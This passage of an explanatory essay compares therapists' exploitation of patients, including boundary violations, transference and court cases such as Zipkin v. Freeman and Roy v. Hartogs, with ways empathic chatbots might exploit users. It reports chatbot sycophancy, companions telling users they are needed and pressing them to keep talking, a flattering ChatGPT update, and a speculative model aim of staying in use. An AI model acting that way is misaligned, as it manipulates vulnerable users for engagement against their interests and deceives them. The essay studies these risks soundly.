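# What therapist misconduct cases teach about exploitation by empathic AI

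## Therapy, its boundaries and the chatbots people confide in

Psychotherapy is the treatment of emotional distress and mental illness through conversation with a trained professional. It depends on patients trusting a near-stranger with things that few of their friends or relatives have heard. Some therapists have abused that trust to take money, favours, comfort or sex from their patients. Clinicians have studied such misconduct for decades, and much of what they now teach about proper conduct in therapy comes from that work.

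People now tell AI chatbots many of the things they tell therapists. A chatbot is empathic AI if its responses to a user's feelings read as understanding, whatever happens inside it. Therapist misconduct cases show in detail how a sympathetic listener can come to do harm, and some of what they show may apply to these chatbots.

### Why the patient talks and the therapist mostly does not

Therapy draws on the patient's memories, wishes and fears, so a patient who holds back leaves the therapist little to work with. But knowing about the therapist's own life can interfere with treatment. In *Clinical Concerns in Boundary Issues* (Psychiatric Times, 1999), the psychiatrist Thomas Gutheil gave the example of a patient who learns that her therapist is Roman Catholic and may then find it harder to talk about an abortion she is considering.

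Some clinicians favour more openness, arguing that a therapist who reveals more seems more human and less of an authority, which makes the patient less dependent. They also point out that therapists constantly reveal things about themselves through speech, body language and even furniture. Gutheil left the decision about how much to disclose to judgement in each case. Even in more open styles of therapy, though, the therapist knows far more about the patient than the patient knows about the therapist, and the two are usually alone.

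Three terms describe the relationship between therapist and patient. The therapeutic alliance is their working bond, which consists of shared goals, agreed tasks and trust. A therapist may strengthen it by acknowledging that a patient's painful experience is familiar. In transference, the patient transfers feelings and expectations from important earlier relationships to the therapist, such as the hope that the therapist will be the ideal parent who grants every childhood wish. Countertransference is the therapist's emotional response to the patient, including needs the therapist may not notice. A therapist acts on it, for example, by letting a debt grow because they are too angry about the unpaid bill to mention it.

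### Boundaries, crossings and violations

A boundary is the limit of appropriate conduct in a professional relationship, such as the fixed end of a session. A boundary crossing is a departure from the usual limits of therapy, such as handing a tissue to a crying patient, and it may help, harm or do neither. A boundary violation is a crossing that harms or exploits the patient. For example, one therapist had a patient return his library books, clean his office to pay part of the bill and fetch his lunch before each session.

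*The Concept of Boundaries in Clinical Practice* (Gutheil and Gabbard, 1993), the standard treatment of the subject, includes that case. It uses "crossing" as a neutral term, whether or not any harm followed. In a 1999 article, Gutheil narrowed the word to harmless departures. The older usage is handier because an observer can record a crossing before anyone knows its effect.

A dual relationship is a second relationship that a therapist has with a client alongside the professional one, such as a business partnership. Psychologists do not forbid all dual relationships. *Boundaries and Multiple Relationships in Psychotherapy* (Barnett and Hynes, 2015) quotes a description of rural practice in which a former client teaches the therapist's son and sits on the library board with the therapist's spouse. The paper explains that the American Psychological Association's ethics code rules out only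 relationships that carry a significant risk of exploiting or harming the client, or are likely to cloud the therapist's judgement.

Gutheil and Gabbard sorted boundaries into nine areas. The examples below are theirs, apart from the emergency session, which comes from the 1999 article.

| Area | A crossing that may be harmless or helpful | A crossing that did harm or is likely to |
|---|---|---|
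| Role | A letter on the patient's behalf | A stern letter to the patient's employer about the workload |
| Time | A longer session in an emergency | Hospital sessions from two to six in the morning |
| Place and space | A visit to intensive care after an overdose | Sessions over lunch or in a parked car |
| Money | A low fee, or none, after open discussion | A growing debt that the therapist never mentions |
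| Gifts and services | Flowers for a birth after years of infertility | Errands and cleaning for the therapist |
| Clothing | A rolled-up sleeve for a blood-pressure reading | Seductive dress on the therapist's part |
| Language | First names, in some treatments | A seductive tone on the telephone |
| Self-disclosure | A neutral example from the therapist's life | The therapist's finances, dreams or sexual fantasies |
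| Physical contact | A handshake | Hugs that stand in for a parent's affection |

Gutheil and Gabbard treat role as the essential boundary and suggest testing it by asking, "Is this what a therapist does?" The answer has changed over time. Freud analysed his own daughter and gave at least one patient a meal, and Melanie Klein analysed a colleague on the bed in her hotel room during a holiday. Gutheil and Gabbard say such conduct is no longer acceptable.

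They judge most crossings by context: who the patient is, what the treatment is for and what the act is likely to mean to that person. A behaviour therapist who takes a phobic patient into a lift is carrying out the treatment, but a therapist who drives a patient home and finishes the session in the parked car will have trouble justifying it. Someone who was abused in childhood may be hurt by a crossing that most patients would hardly notice.

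Whether the therapist and patient can discuss a crossing also matters, because discussion often removes its potential for harm. One analyst agreed to attend a patient's wedding, then reconsidered and declined, but later went to the funeral of the patient's first child. The patient found both decisions supportive, and the two agreed afterwards that the original acceptance had been a mistake. Another therapist, while interpreting a patient's dream about Nazis, mentioned that other patients had had similar dreams. The patient felt violated by this but could say so only later.

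Barnett and Hynes turn the same approach into questions for a therapist to answer before acting. Whose needs does the act serve? Would the client welcome it? Will it make the client more independent over time, or more dependent on the therapist?

This approach suits clinicians better than outsiders, who see the act without the treatment around it. Gutheil and Gabbard complained that juries and licensing boards often take any boundary crossing as a sign of sexual misconduct. In one Massachusetts case, the board inferred a sexual relationship from the evident intimacy between doctor and patient, and the doctor was eventually exonerated. The inference has some basis, because sexual misconduct usually begins with smaller violations, but many smaller violations never lead to sexual misconduct. Gutheil and Gabbard drew on case vignettes and their experience as consultants, and they called for empirical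 study. Their article is a good guide to where trouble starts, but it has no data on how often this happens.

### The chatbots and what they store

People take their troubles to companion apps, general assistants and mental-health products. Companion apps are chatbots sold for friendship, romance or emotional support. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines five popular ones: Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky. To varying degrees, these apps let users choose a character's appearance, age and life story, and they supplement the text chat with features such as synthetic voices and generated images.

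People use general assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, for many tasks, including emotional support. Mental-health products are apps offered specifically for psychological problems. The distinction between mental-health products and companion apps is blurry. Replika's maker sells it as a friend or lover, but also advertises better well-being and covers the user's mental health in the sign-up survey.

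Rauh and colleagues cite a count of 16 active companion apps in 2022 and 337 by July 2025. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025), a scan of 110 companion platforms, estimated that they received 1.1 to 2.2 billion visits a month worldwide, with an average session of three and a half minutes. But it concluded that bonds with general-purpose chatbots were still more common than bonds with companion platforms.

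Memory, which stores facts about a user and brings them into later conversations, makes these exchanges more like a course of therapy. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026), ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes, which the system wrote mostly when the user gave a clear cue, such as asking it to remember a trip. A year later, OpenAI added a background process that reviews past chats and builds a picture of the user without being asked. The 2026 version extends that process and revises the picture over time.

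According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the feature can draw on past chats, saved notes, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users can read a summary of what it holds, but the summary is incomplete. OpenAI warns that sensitive information can appear in memory. Deleting a chat does not delete any separate note the system made from it. In the version for healthcare organisations, the newer memory is off by default, and OpenAI tells customers not to enter patients' health information when using it, because its health-privacy agreement with them does not cover the feature.

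Remembering what someone said is not in itself a boundary violation. Gutheil and Gabbard mention one theorist who thought that a therapist breaks the boundary of time merely by bringing up an earlier session, but they say most clinicians would find this extreme because therapy depends on continuity. Who controls a chatbot's memory is a more serious question. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, describes users who found that most of their older chats had vanished. The company decided what was kept and what was deleted, so users also could not be sure that conversations they wanted gone would really disappear.

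### How many people use them for support

Estimates of how many adults use chatbots for emotional support in 2026 range from one in ten to about a third, largely because researchers asked different groups different questions. The lowest comes from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February. It found that 49% used chatbots. One in ten adults, and one in five of those under 30, used them for emotional support. Fewer people used them for companionship.

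Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) gives a much higher figure, 27% of adult internet users in the United States. The survey, which Elon University ran in May, counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for any of seven personal purposes, including amusement. Half of them agreed that they talk through personal problems or feelings with AI, which is 13 or 14% of adult internet users and not far from Pew's result.

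The highest estimate covers only adults who used generative AI. In the study reported in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026), nearly a third of these users had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, it was almost half. Heavy reliance therefore seems to be most common among the people a therapist would treat with the most care.

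The Washington Times (2026) reports RAND Corporation research finding that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had sought help from chatbots when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Most of these users had told nobody. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) found that 35% of 1,000 US adults had tried a companion app and that 8% called themselves frequent users. Some respondents may have counted ChatGPT as a companion app, which would help explain why the 35% figure is so high.

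Companies can also look at the conversations themselves. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automated classifier on about 639,000 conversations, after filtering for unique users, and found that in 6% of them users sought advice on what to do in their own lives. Some of these users said they had come to Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional.

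Strong attachment appears to affect a small proportion of users. Platformer reported OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With more than 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. The audience has grown since then, and Sensor Tower (2026) estimated that the mobile app alone had one billion monthly users in May 2026.

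In the Elon survey, 39% of the people who used AI for personal purposes had told it things they would not tell other people, but only 31% had much trust that their conversations were private. At least some of them therefore confided in AI without much trust that what they said would stay private.

### Exploitation and its four possible sources

Exploitation means using a person's trust or vulnerability for someone else's benefit and against that person's interests. It requires both gain and harm, so a therapist who gives bad advice in good faith or who simply charges the agreed fee isn't exploiting anyone. Gutheil and Gabbard report the view that the fee is the only material gain a therapist may properly take from the work, so any other gain deserves close scrutiny. A chatbot subscription is the closest equivalent to that fee, but income that depends on keeping a lonely user attached is harder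 to defend.

When a secret told in therapy is misused, the person who benefits is usually the therapist who heard it. With a chatbot, someone else may benefit. Exploitation could come from the company's commercial aims, training that rewards behaviour nobody intended, an outsider who misuses the system, or the model's own goals. The evidence for these four sources differs greatly.

Commercial aims are the best documented, because anyone can inspect the product. Rauh and colleagues looked for "dark patterns", interface designs that benefit the designer at the user's expense. In each of the five apps, they followed a script, bought a subscription, cancelled it, and recorded what happened after 4 and 25 hours away. All five contained substantial dark patterns that served revenue or engagement, and the team counted 87 instances in how the apps presented or withheld information. HiWaifu, for instance,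 played a full-screen video advertisement whenever the user opened a chat, and when the user closed it, the app suggested talking to similar characters. The count does not measure how many users were harmed. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* gives a reason to expect some harm, which is that a company's decisions about price and access affect users more once they are attached to a companion.

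Training can have a similar result without anyone intending it. Developers have a model produce answers, score them, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If agreeable answers score well, the model becomes agreeable, even when the user needs to hear something else. The clearest example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. Anthropic found it in 9% of Claude's guidance conversations and in 25% of those about relationships, and suspects that training for helpfulness and empathy is part of the cause. Sycophancy becomes exploitation only if someone gains from it, for example because users stay longer, and these percentages don't measure that.

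Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company intended a chatbot's behaviour or whether it was an accident of training. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described AI companions that told them they were needed and pressed them to keep talking. A designer may have asked for that behaviour, or training may have favoured it because it held people's attention. In a 2025 post on emotional uses of Claude, Anthropic listed training and business incentives as separate ways AI might come to exploit users' emotions.

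*Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) describes platforms on which anyone can create an AI partner by writing instructions in ordinary language and then share it with other users. A third party, such as a swindler, could use these platforms to build a character that coaxes secrets or money out of people. This is an inference from how the platforms work, and the study does not count victims.

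The most speculative source of exploitation is a model's own goals. A model might in principle pursue an aim that neither its maker nor any outsider gave it, such as staying in use, and exploit a user's sympathy to achieve it. A companion chatbot's message that it needs the user is poor evidence of such an aim, because a model that has learned from human writing can produce that sentence without needing anything. Commercial design and ordinary training are enough to explain what the Dublin team and the interviewed users reported. Researchers could hardly determine whether a model has its own goals from conversation logs alone, since the same words would appear either way. They have to test for such goals by experimenting on the models.

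## Theory: why trust in a helper can be exploited, and whether the account fits AI

Clinicians explain that a patient can agree to something and still be exploited by it because patients come to depend on the person helping them. Transference also gives the helper authority that the helper has not earned in their relationship, and what the patient discloses shows the helper where the patient is weak. The helper is therefore partly responsible for the patient's agreement and cannot use it as an excuse.

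### Freud's two reasons

Freud's *Observations on Transference-Love* (1915) worked out much of this for one situation, in which a woman falls in love with the doctor analysing her. Introducing a 1993 reprint, the psychiatrist Glen Gabbard noted that some of Freud's well-known followers had violated professional boundaries with patients around the time he wrote it, and that Freud may have meant the paper as a warning.

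Freud observed that when a patient who has fallen in love with her doctor breaks off treatment, she falls in love with a second doctor, and then with a third. He concluded that the treatment induces the love and that the doctor has no reason to be proud of it. The patient believes the doctor partly because of what somebody else once meant to her, and the feeling gives him influence well before she declares it. Freud attributed her earlier docility and her readiness to accept his explanations to affection, and he remarked that one could apparently obtain anything from a love like this.

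Freud argued that a doctor should not return a patient's love, even if both were free. He based this on technique rather than the usual moral rule. If the doctor returned her love, the patient would repeat in life what she ought to remember and talk about, and the treatment would lose its influence over her. Freud also rejected pretending to return her feelings while avoiding anything physical, because treatment depends on truthfulness and a doctor caught in a lie loses all authority. Instead, the doctor should leave her longing unsatisfied without suppressing it, so that it keeps motivating her work in treatment. Freud called this abstinence, but he did not mean refusing the patient everything, which he thought no sick person could tolerate.

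Freud also argued on ethical grounds that the analyst could not take personal advantage of the patient's love, because the analyst had evoked it by starting the treatment. He considered transference-love genuine, if somewhat less free and less realistic than other love, and rejected the argument that it was an illusion and her consent therefore worthless. "The patient's willingness makes no difference," he wrote, except to put the whole responsibility on the analyst.

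The technical reason applies only where there is a treatment that could be harmed, but the ethical reason could apply to anyone who arouses strong feelings by offering help.

Later clinicians softened the rule of abstinence. Gutheil and Gabbard adopt the psychoanalyst Patrick Casement's distinction between "libidinal demands" and "growth needs". Satisfying a libidinal demand, such as a wish for romance, is unethical and harmful. An unmet growth need, such as the wish to be understood, holds the patient back. The two are hard to separate when a therapist tries to make up for bad parenting, because the patient may take the effort as a promise. Casement had doubts even about a meal Freud gave one patient, because by taking responsibility for one part of the man's life, Freud might have seemed ready to take over the rest.

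By this standard, a chatbot that listens patiently may be meeting a growth need, while a companion app that sells romance offers what a therapist must refuse. Some psychoanalytic writers object even to the listening. An advice column from the American Psychoanalytic Association (APsA) contrasts chatbots' endless affirmation with "optimal frustration", the analyst Heinz Kohut's term for the manageable disappointments that teach people they are not the centre of the universe. In Damage's *Mirroring and Pseudo-Empathy*, the media scholar Catherine Liu adds that a patient may experience the end of a session as an act of aggression. She considers this feeling valuable material for treatment, but a chatbot that is always available never provokes it.

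Both writers overstate how uniformly chatbots flatter users, since Anthropic found sycophancy in only a minority of Claude's guidance conversations. They also assume that users come to chatbots to grow, but someone who can't sleep may only want company.

### How the argument reached the courts

In *Zipkin v. Freeman* (Supreme Court of Missouri, 1968), a doctor had sent Ada Margaret Zipkin, a farmer's wife, to a psychiatrist, Dr Freeman, about headaches and chronic diarrhoea. The symptoms disappeared after about two months. Dr Freeman told her they would return if she stopped treatment, and she continued twice a week at $17.50 an hour. She came to feel nothing for her family and to believe she was in love with him, and he said he loved her too.

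Freeman presented what followed as therapy. He took her on trips and to swimming parties, which he called group therapy. He asked about her inheritance, and she put $14,000 into a farm with him. He told her she had an unconscious desire to be a man, and had her saw wood and build fences to get rid of it. To release her hostility towards her family, she sued her husband and her brother, broke into her old home and took her husband's suits for Freeman to wear. She also became his mistress. She testified that she had tried to follow every instruction she could recall, because he had told her this was what she needed to get well.

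A jury awarded Zipkin $17,000 from Freeman. The case reached the state's highest court because his insurer refused to pay, arguing that nothing Freeman did was a professional service and that any "butcher, baker, beggar man or thief" could have done it. The court ruled against the insurer but cut its share to $5,000 plus interest. It traced the harm to Freeman's mishandling of the transference and thought Zipkin would have been harmed even if there had been "ballroom dancing instead of sexual relations". It cited an English case, *Landau v. Werner* (1961), in which a psychiatrist was liable after he took out to tea and dinner a patient who had fallen in love with him.

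One judge, joined by two colleagues, agreed with the result but not with this reasoning. He thought Freeman's treatment had at some point stopped, and that sending a patient out to steal was an ordinary wrong that needed no theory of transference. The criticism is fair, because Freeman's orders would have been wrong whoever received them, though transference helps explain why Zipkin obeyed.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, went further in *Simmons v. United States* (1986). Jerrie Simmons, a member of the Chehalis Tribe who had been abused as a child, began counselling with a government social worker in 1973. In 1978 he encouraged her to act on the attraction she said she felt for him, and a sexual relationship began the next year. The tribal chairwoman warned his supervisor in January 1980, who did nothing. Simmons later needed hospital treatment and attempted suicide. She won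 $150,000 from the government.

The court relied on a psychologist's evidence that a patient in successful therapy comes to see the therapist as a powerful, benevolent parent, so sex with the therapist causes harm similar to sex with a parent. The court used this account to decide that Simmons had sued in time. Her dependence had made it hard for her to see that the counsellor had caused her illness, and she had blamed herself until a psychiatrist explained the cause in 1983. The court also used the account to hold the government liable, because the counsellor's abuse of this transference could not be separated from the counselling the government employed him to provide.

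Neither court based its ruling on consent. But when the government described the relationship as a love affair with a married man, the Ninth Circuit replied that this description missed the point of a complaint against a mental health professional.

The court also explained why it held therapists to a stricter standard than lawyers, ministers or gynaecologists, whose sexual involvement with clients may be just as exploitative. Those professions do not offer a treatment based on handling transference. This reasoning makes the ruling hard to extend to AI, because the makers of general assistants and companion apps don't offer such a treatment either.

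The science behind the distinction is also open to question. *Psychiatrist-Patient Boundary Issues Following Treatment Termination* points out that many psychiatric practitioners either do not use the concept of transference or deny its validity, and that those who use it often also find transference outside therapy. The paper expresses doubt that the concept has enough scientific acceptance to be used in court. If transference occurs everywhere, it is more plausible that chatbot users experience it, but harder to argue that it creates a special duty.

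### Dependence, transference and disclosure with a chatbot

Unlike most patients, many chatbot users never decide to seek help. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 US adults who used general assistants for emotional support, through interviews, focus groups and, for eight of them, a four-week diary. Most had started with tasks such as coursework or planning and drifted into personal matters. One realised this only when they wondered why a conversation was so upsetting. Several had stopped therapy because of barriers such as cost. Dependence can evidently develop without anyone asking for treatment, but the study cannot show how often this happens because it was small and included only people who already used chatbots for emotional support.

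Novák's *Not Therapists, But Therapy* summarises a dispute among psychoanalysts about whether users also form a transference to the chatbot. Some analysts say they do, because users become angry with chatbots, depend on them and feel that chatbots listen better than a therapist. Others reply that true transference requires another human being with an unconscious mind, and that without one the feelings remain in the user's head and nobody can work them through.

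APsA's *Questioning Artificial Intelligence in Psychoanalysis*, written by a computer scientist who became an analyst, is mostly sceptical. A machine with no past and no inner life would only simulate the analyst's position, and transference would be reduced to role-play. The user might respond to it as a person and then suddenly remember that it is a thing. But companion apps already provide a consistent personality and a detailed fictional biography, which the essay allows could let transference unfold at times.

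Much of the sceptical case concerns whether a chatbot could be an analyst, not whether it could do harm. Rabeyron (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and psychoanalysis*, explains that analysts handle transference by processing the feelings it stirs up in them, and an AI has no such feelings to process. That is a good reason to doubt that an AI can treat people, but the lack of such feelings does not protect users, since the Missouri court blamed Zipkin's injuries on strong feelings that nobody handled properly.

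Knowing that the other party is a machine does not seem to prevent the feelings. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes users who know that a chatbot is programmed and still attribute intentions to it. Novák, an analyst, felt understood, and even "contained", in a conversation with Claude about this subject. This is only one person's experience, however, and feeling understood does not by itself amount to transference. To show transference, a researcher would have to find patterns from the user's earlier relationships in the new one.

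*Contextual Variability in Personality From Significant–Other Knowledge and Relational Selves* describes transference as an ordinary process in which cues from a new person trigger stored knowledge of someone important. This theory from personality psychology concerns relationships between people, but it could easily be tested with AI by giving a chatbot some of a parent's mannerisms and seeing whether the user starts treating it like the parent. The closest evidence so far is more general. *Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships* (Saracini, Cornejo-Plaza and Cippitani, 2025) cites studies in which people with anxious or avoidant habits in close relationships were more likely to engage emotionally with AI. Those habits apparently carry over to chatbots, but it is unknown whether feelings about a particular parent do too.

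A chatbot may gain unearned authority without any transference. Rabeyron thinks it fits the role that the analyst Jacques Lacan called the "subject supposed to know", because it can pass for an expert on any topic. Bertina and Shakeri (2026), in *Irresponsible Counselors*, instead attribute this authority to fluent language and a confident tone, which users rely on because they can't directly check the quality of advice. Such trust is presumably easier to correct than transference, since a few obvious mistakes should weaken it.

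Disclosure is the step in the clinical argument that applies best to AI. According to *Perceived Support Is Not Psychological Change*, people often disclose personal information more readily to digital agents than to humans, partly because they are less afraid of judgement. One of Vecchione's participants felt judged by real people even while knowing they were not judging. The clinical and AI cases differ in who holds the knowledge. Freeman learned about Zipkin's inheritance and used it himself, whereas a chatbot with memory can bring a user's weak points into its replies automatically, without anyone at the company reading them.

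### A helper without desires

The most serious objection to the comparison is that a chatbot has no desires and therefore no countertransference. In the clinical account, the harm starts with something the therapist wants. Freud warned doctors about vanity and their own longing for love, and Freeman wanted money, labour and a mistress. Novák observes that a chatbot is never irritable and asks nothing of us in return. *Between echo and presence* (Schimmenti and Costanzo, 2026) describes what lies beneath its responsiveness as "a reflection without subjectivity". It is therefore hard to see who would be exploiting the user.

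The usual reply is that the party who gains from exploitation need not be the one talking to the user. Saracini and colleagues write that AI systems do not "want" to manipulate users, but that developers have programmed them to maximise engagement. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) names commercial incentives and badly chosen training objectives among the causes of harm, and cites the companion chatbot XiaoIce, which its developers explicitly optimised for engagement. Such a system could learn to cling to a user, as a lonely therapist might, because clinging increases engagement.

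This reply shows that exploitation without desire is possible, but it is weaker evidence that exploitation is happening. Every paid therapist also has a financial interest in the next session, and a company can make money from people who get what they came for and leave. The general claim that developers have built these systems to maximise engagement needs evidence for each product, because a companion app that sells subscriptions may have quite different incentives from a general assistant used mostly for work. Training experiments can help supply that evidence.

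A revenue target is also a poor match for countertransference. Freeman focused on one woman, wanting first her attention, then her money, and then her husband's property. A company mostly wants the same few things from every user, such as time, payment and data. It would therefore probably cause a narrower range of harm to many more people than in most cases in the clinical literature.

A training reward is an even weaker substitute, because it can produce a helper that does harm without anyone profiting. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so flattering that it endorsed harmful ideas. The company withdrew the update within days. Vecchione and colleagues quote its admission that it had not treated the problem as a reason to delay the launch, which looks more like carelessness than exploitation.

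Knox and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by asking about harm rather than exploitation. They count an AI companion as harmful if people are worse off than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. They then trace each harmful trait to its possible causes and effects. One trait is the lack of a natural ending. Therapy is meant to end, and Freud wanted the patient to keep her capacity for love ready for life afterwards. A companion can go on indefinitely, and some Replika users have described guilt at abandoning theirs. Commercial incentives may contribute to this trait, but so may the fact that software does not age or die, and nobody has to gain from that. Knox and colleagues call their causal links speculative, and they drew the traits from real incidents, expert discussion and science fiction, so their account is best read as a list of hypotheses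 to test.

### The company's power to change the relationship

In *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026), the philosopher Benjamin Lange argues that personal relationships presuppose three conditions: each party's contributions come from that party and not from an outsider's specifications, no outsider can decide at will how either party behaves, and no outsider can replace either party while the relationship formally continues. His argument does not depend on transference or on a view about what the chatbot feels.

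AI companions fail all three, because the company behind them can do each of these things. In February 2023, Replika's maker removed sexual role-play from the app. Users found that companions they had known for months had become cold, or "a different person". They could complain to the companion, but it had not made the decision and could not answer for it. Lange calls the company's position unilateral relationship revision power, and considers it wrong to encourage the expectations that come with a personal relationship under such conditions, unless something outweighs the wrong. The objection resembles Casement's worry about the meal, because the product implies a commitment that nothing inside the conversation can keep.

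Therapy has no close equivalent to a company's power to change a companion. The supervisor in Simmons's case could have removed her counsellor but could not have rewritten his personality overnight. This power is not exploitative in itself. Companies need it to repair a companion, and OpenAI used it to withdraw its flattering update. Users also have some powers that patients lack, such as choosing the companion's character at the outset. Lange's point still holds, because it concerns whether the company has to answer to the user for a change, even a good one.

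Kirk and colleagues (2025) treat the relationship as a question of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values, and call for "socioaffective alignment". In Lange's summary of their position, user and AI together create a social and emotional system that changes over time, so judging single exchanges is not enough. *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* (2025) cites the same work for the view that traditional technical approaches to alignment are insufficient.

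A chatbot might give an unobjectionable answer every day for six months and still leave the user unable to manage without it. The user's wish to continue would then be partly a product of the relationship, which matters for consent. Freud said something close to this about the patient's willingness. The relationship's effect is hard to measure because people's wishes change over six months anyway, so a researcher would also need to follow similar people who did not use the chatbot.

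### Free choice and paternalism

One objection to these arguments is that adults should be free to choose their own relationships. Lange cites John Danaher, who has defended the possibility of friendship with robots, and Sven Nyholm, who allows that relationships with them can be genuine though asymmetric. If they are right, it seems paternalistic to treat every user as a patient who needs protection from their own feelings. Novák finds the profession's objections to AI defensive and suspects that many people will find simulated understanding good enough. Vecchione's participants valued having someone or something to talk to immediately, at low cost and without judgement.

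The objection defeats part of the therapy model. Freud's technical reason for abstinence does not apply to a person who wants company and gets it, because there is no treatment to spoil. The model also gives no good reason to forbid adults from having an affectionate chatbot.

His ethical reason is harder to dismiss because it restricts the helper, not the person seeking help. It applies even if the user is competent and the attachment is real. A company that encourages dependence remains responsible for what it gains from it, whatever the user has agreed to. Proposals for a legal duty of loyalty on AI companies take a similar approach.

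Vecchione and colleagues argue that choice is constrained when the alternatives are unaffordable or missing. One participant relied on a bot to talk things through, but wished for a person instead and would not wish the situation on anybody. Still, people with few options can make a choice, and taking the chatbot away would have left that participant with even fewer.

Knox and colleagues offer a better way to tell respect for choice from indulgence. They distinguish what a person wants now from what that person wants to want, as with a smoker who wants a cigarette but also wants to quit. A companion that helps a user keep to their own decision to talk less is hardly paternalistic. If a user has thought it over and still wants the companion, the objection that people should be free to choose still holds, unless the company has worked to produce that wish.

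## Case histories: how therapists came to exploit patients

Therapists who exploit a patient usually begin with something small. Gutheil and Gabbard, building on earlier work by Gabbard and by the psychiatrist Robert Simon, describe a common order of events. Therapist and patient go from last names to first names, and personal conversation starts to intrude on the clinical work. Then the therapist starts touching the patient, first with pats on the shoulder and later with massages or hugs. They take trips outside the office, hold sessions over lunch, sometimes with alcohol, and then go to dinner, films and other social events. Sex comes last, and therapists rarely move to it straight from talking.

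The time therapists take to make the relationship sexual varies widely. Pelka's *Sexual Malpractice* includes the case of Judith Daire, whose psychiatrist was ending sessions with an embrace and a kiss on the cheek in 1971, kissing her on the lips by 1975, and having sex with her by 1976. Another patient's therapist took nine months.

Small steps matter because each one makes the next easier to justify. One therapist was pouring coffee when his patient walked in, and he felt he had to offer her some. She brought doughnuts to the next session. This may have harmed nobody, but the sessions had begun to look like social visits.

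Simon describes a case that developed in a similar way, except that the therapist gained from it. A patient returned library books, cleaned the office and fetched lunch for her therapist. The books came first, as a favour. He suggested the cleaning only when she had trouble paying her bill, which gave him a reason to ask, and by then she was already used to doing things for him.

Exploitation can also be purely financial. *This Couldn't Happen to Me* (Norris, Gutheil and Strasburger, 2003) describes a psychiatrist who treated a woman for ten years and during that time sold her two boats she had never seen. He bought her silver service, valued at $1,600, for $200, and accepted a refrigerator and a dining table as gifts. Meanwhile, her unpaid therapy bill grew. She sold him her father's coin collection for $1,000 to get one of the boats into the water. Within a year, the bank had repossessed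 the boat and she had declared bankruptcy.

Anonymous vignettes like these explain little about why the patient stayed. Three cases that reached courts or licensing authorities give more detail.

### Julie Roy and Renatus Hartogs

Julie Roy was a secretary at Esquire magazine when she began seeing the Manhattan psychiatrist Renatus Hartogs in early 1969. Mason and Stitham reconstructed the case from court documents in *The Expensive Dalliance*. The psychologist who referred Roy had diagnosed schizophrenia with paranoid ideas. Roy was depressed, cried and slept too much, and thought she looked grotesque. She had separated from her husband and then had a relationship with a woman. According to Time, she felt guilty about that relationship.

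Roy testified that within a few weeks Hartogs proposed sex as treatment. He told her that sex with a man was important in treating homosexuality, and that if she learned to love him she could go on to love someone more suitable. He tried to explain transference and gave her a book with a page marked to show her that this was normal. Freud had used transference to explain why a doctor must refuse a patient's love.

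As Time reported it, Roy's case closely followed the usual sequence until she and Hartogs moved to the couch. They held hands across his desk, then kissed, then lay down together. By May she was partly undressed, and when she was uncomfortable he told her she had to overcome her squeamishness. That summer she gave in and had sex with him, which he called progress. In the autumn she stopped paying his fee of $10 a session. Mason and Stitham say she stopped because she resented paying for sex, but Time reported that Hartogs waived the fee and hired her to type letters at $3 each.

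Neither account describes Hartogs cutting Roy off from friends or relatives. Her marriage had already broken down, and the psychologist had referred her to him. He became her employer as well as her doctor, which gave her another reason to stay. She broke off the relationship in September 1970, then begged him a few days later to take her back. He refused to see her or to recommend another therapist. She sued him in 1971 and was later admitted to a psychiatric ward twice.

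At the trial in 1975, Hartogs denied everything. He said an injury from a concentration camp made intercourse impossible, and that Roy was an incurable schizophrenic who could not tell fantasy from reality. Her illness had made her easier to persuade, and he now used it to discredit her. But other former patients testified that he had had sex with them during the same period, and the jury believed Roy.

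Hartogs had also argued that New York no longer allowed people to sue over seduction. In *Roy v. Hartogs*, Judge Myers (1975) rejected this argument before any evidence was heard, assuming that Roy's allegations were true. He held that a psychiatrist has a fiduciary duty to a patient, meaning a legal duty to act loyally in the interests of someone who has entrusted you with power over their affairs. He compared the relationship to that of guardian and ward, in which consent is no defence, and described the alleged wrong as coercion by someone with "overpowering influence and trust".

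The jury awarded Roy $250,000 in compensation and $100,000 in punitive damages. The trial court cut the compensation to $50,000 because Roy had been ill before she met Hartogs and had not proved lasting harm. In *Roy v. Hartogs* (1976), the Appellate Term of the Supreme Court of New York limited the compensation to $25,000 and struck out the punitive damages. It called Hartogs's conduct inexcusable but did not think the evidence showed malice. Two of the judges saw only professional incompetence, and a third would have awarded nothing because Roy had consented.

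New York courts have since settled part of this dispute. An appeal court held in *Dupree v Giugliano* (2011) that a mental health provider who has sex with a patient departs from the standard of care, whether or not the provider calls it treatment. But the state's highest court agreed in 2012 that jurors could find the patient partly at fault, and it again struck out punitive damages, according to Troutman's *New York Court of Appeals Finds That Consensual Sexual Relationship Constitutes Malpractice*.

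### Marty Markowitz and Isaac Herschkopf

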